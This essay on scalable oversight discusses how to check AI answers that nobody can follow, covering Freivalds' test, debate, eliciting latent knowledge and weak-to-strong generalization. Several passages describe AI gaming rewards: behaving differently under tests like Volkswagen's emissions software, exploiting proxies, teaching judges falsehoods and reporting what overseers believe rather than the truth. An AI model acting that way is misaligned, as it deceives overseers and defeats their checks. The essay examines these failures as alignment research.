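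Outside researchers noticed the result in the paper's summary, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). One of them, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, thinks it may matter more than the theorem OpenAI announced. Zamir found the paper long, confusing and badly written. Ryan Williams of MIT called the method a completely new framework but could not yet explain precisely how it works.

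A proof checker can reward correct answers that nobody follows, but it doesn't show which ones are important or how to use the same idea elsewhere. Lean, for example, would have accepted the theorem about matrices whether or not anybody noticed the other result. Specialists now sometimes accept a result before they understand it. In Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher whose own paper was the starting point for an AI proof presumes that the proof is correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly exists, but finds the model's account of its reasoning opaque.

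### Testing the result instead of the reasoning

People can sometimes test whether an answer works without an argument for it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors could see that it relieved pain long before John Vane explained how, in 1971.

Computer scientists have a very cheap test for matrix multiplication. Suppose an AI says that *C* is the product of the matrices *A* and *B*. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a judge can check this as follows:

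1. Choose a random column *x* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *x*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *x*, and compare the two answers.

If *C* is wrong, the answers differ at least half the time. After 20 repetitions, the chance of missing the error is below one in a million. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the 20 repetitions take around 6 billion simple steps, whereas the textbook method takes a trillion multiplications. The judge doesn't need to know how the AI found *C*.

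This test checks one matrix product at a time, so it would not show that a new method is fast for matrices too large to try. The claim that every possible method needs an exponent of at least 9/4 requires a proof, because no number of tests could establish it.

Testing is also a poor way to rule out rare failures. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses on average, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent tests without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need to run about three million tests without a failure. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, they can't run those tests in the real world.

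For other decisions, such as economic policy, the result comes too late to use as a reward. A flaw in a contract may also stay hidden until a dispute ten years later. If the AI is rewarded on a quicker proxy instead, it may exploit the proxy. If the decision is irreversible, the result also comes too late to undo any harm.

A system can also behave differently during a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in some Volkswagen diesel cars recognised emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but training an AI to pass tests could produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it. An argument that the judge understood might have revealed the problem that the test results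 did not.

### Trusting what an AI learned from checked cases

Developers can also train an AI on questions whose answers people can check, and hope that what it learns carries over to questions whose answers they can't. But the AI may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose an AI is trained to recognise skin cancer from photographs in which doctors usually placed a ruler beside the cancers. It may learn to look for rulers, and then fail at a hospital that doesn't use them.

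Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes a way to avoid this, which Barnes explained the following year under the name *imitative generalisation*. Instead of training a model to predict answers directly, developers search for a set of hypotheses, *z*, that would help a person predict them. They look for the *z* with the highest score:

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*)

P(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the hypotheses *z* before seeing the data. P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*) is the probability a person who has read *z* would assign to the correct answer *y*ᵢ in the checked case *x*ᵢ. Σ sums over all the checked cases. People then use the best *z* to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate their judgments. A doctor who read that rulers tend to appear in the photographs that show cancer would know not to rely on this at another hospital.

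For an AI that has learned a language from untranslated texts, *z* might be a dictionary and a grammar. People could judge whether these were plausible even if the AI had no short argument for its translation of a particular sentence. But if *z* has to contain everything a capable model knows, nobody can read it. Christiano therefore suggested representing *z* with another AI and helping people assess it with a method such as amplification or debate, but obfuscated arguments could then arise again.

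*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses the related problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The video would look normal, but the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. Developers train a second model, the reporter, to read the first model's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

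Developers can reward the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that says what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters' answers differ only when the video misleads people, and those are the cases where developers need the truth. Christiano and his co-authors considered many training methods that might favour the honest reporter, and found a possible way for each to fail.

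OpenAI tested a version of this hope in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a weak model to label examples, then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap this closed between the weak model's score and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on weak labels, the weak labels have closed half of the gap.

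On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. It did better when training also rewarded confidence in its own answers where they differed from the weaker model's labels. But ordinary training closed only about a tenth of the gap on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. That is discouraging because scalable oversight often depends on similar judgements of quality.

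*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without outside labels. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others and none logically contradicts another. On questions about common misconceptions and on checking grade-school mathematics, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. The method failed to teach the model an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because the model did not already make this distinction.

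These results suggest that an AI may often give correct answers that its supervisors could not have checked, but they don't give people a way to tell which answers are correct. The researchers could measure success because they had the correct labels, which nobody will have for the questions where this kind of training is most needed. A capable model might also learn to predict its supervisors' mistakes, especially human mistakes, since it was trained on so much human writing.

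### Teaching the judge

People may become able to check an answer they can't check today if they learn the ideas behind it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that correspond to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that differed from what human games contain.

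Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't have, but that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". Some of the improvement could be due to practice or, with only four players, to chance. The players were also among the best in the world, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary judge could learn the same concepts.

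Teaching the judge could loosen the capability cap while still requiring the judge to approve the argument. A Go player who had learned the idea behind Move 37 might have approved it in advance. But an AI rewarded for the judge's approval can also benefit from teaching the judge something false. Chess players would discover a false idea when it lost them games. In a subject with no quick test, people would first have to check the lessons, perhaps through a debate about them.

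Mathematicians are now trying to learn from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk reports that by 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explaining its methods to colleagues. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge thinks much of the code may be unnecessary and the argument could become far simpler. If so, the proof is hard to follow partly because of how Claude and Alpöge wrote it, and people may eventually be able to check it themselves.

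### Whether people should want unexplained answers

People could also do without answers that nobody can explain. Irving and colleagues argued that stronger AI trained without a method like debate may be less trustworthy, and therefore dangerous to use. They thought people would still gain most of the value by waiting for equally strong AI trained by debate or amplification, as long as the delay was acceptable. This is a good reply if requiring checkable arguments only delays equally strong AI, but a weaker one if it limits what AI can do, because some answers would never arrive.

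Waiting does little harm when nobody urgently needs the answer. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof because a committee of five physicists first wants "to be convinced that it is correct". Physicists can keep using the theory in the meantime, since its predictions already match their data. A patient with a fatal disease would be harmed much more if researchers held back a treatment until somebody understood it.

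Debate can leave such questions open honestly only if the judge rewards justified admissions of ignorance. In the vacation example of Irving and colleagues, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. Bob could defeat this claim by naming an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Such admissions would also show developers which questions debate can't settle, so they could try a proof checker or a safe test instead.

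But a company that lets its AI say "I don't know" may lose business to one whose AI gives an answer, and the company that takes the risk may not bear most of the harm. Suppose an unchecked system would earn a company 10 million dollars but has a 1% chance of causing 5 billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 50 million dollars, so society would be better off without the system. If the company would pay for only 2% of the damage, its own expected loss is 1 million dollars, and it still expects to profit.

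AI companies already release mathematical work that few people can follow. Hindustan Times reports that at a Royal Society meeting in October 2026, many mathematicians criticised the companies for flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers and keeping details secret. According to Infobae, Zamir told New Scientist that he didn't know whether anyone at OpenAI had reviewed the matrix paper before it came out. This shows that when a mistake would do little harm, companies will publish answers before people understand them, but it is only weak evidence that they would act on such answers when running a power grid.

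### Requiring checkable arguments only when the stakes are high

Developers could reduce the cost by requiring checkable arguments only for decisions that might cause serious harm. Suppose those decisions account for a share *h* of an AI's computation and making them checkable takes *f* times as much computation. The total is then 1 + *h*(*f* − 1) times what it would be without the requirement. The table gives the result if *h* is 5% and computing power doubles every year:

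| Factor for a checkable answer | Total computation | Delay if every answer must be checkable | Delay if 5% must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 times as much | 3.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 1,000 | about 51 times as much | 10 years | 5.7 years |

This option helps a great deal when the factor is moderate, but much less when it is very large. It does not help with a high-stakes question whose answer has no winning argument.

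The remaining decisions are safer to leave unchecked when the stakes are low, which Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes as a setting where a small number of decisions never matters much. Testing results works well there because developers have time to notice bad behaviour and retrain the AI before the harm adds up. For example, if an AI recommends films badly for a week, its developers can see that users are unhappy and correct it.

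But developers also have to know in advance which decisions are high-stakes. This can be hard to tell, because the same one-line change to a network's settings may be harmless in most places but shut down a hospital in another. If an AI classifies the decisions, developers need a reason to trust its classifications. A model that learns to exploit carelessly assigned rewards on everyday tasks could also carry the habit into high-stakes ones, where the judge would face a debater with more practice at misleading people. Using separate models might prevent this, but the high-stakes model could then learn only from the slower, more expensive training.
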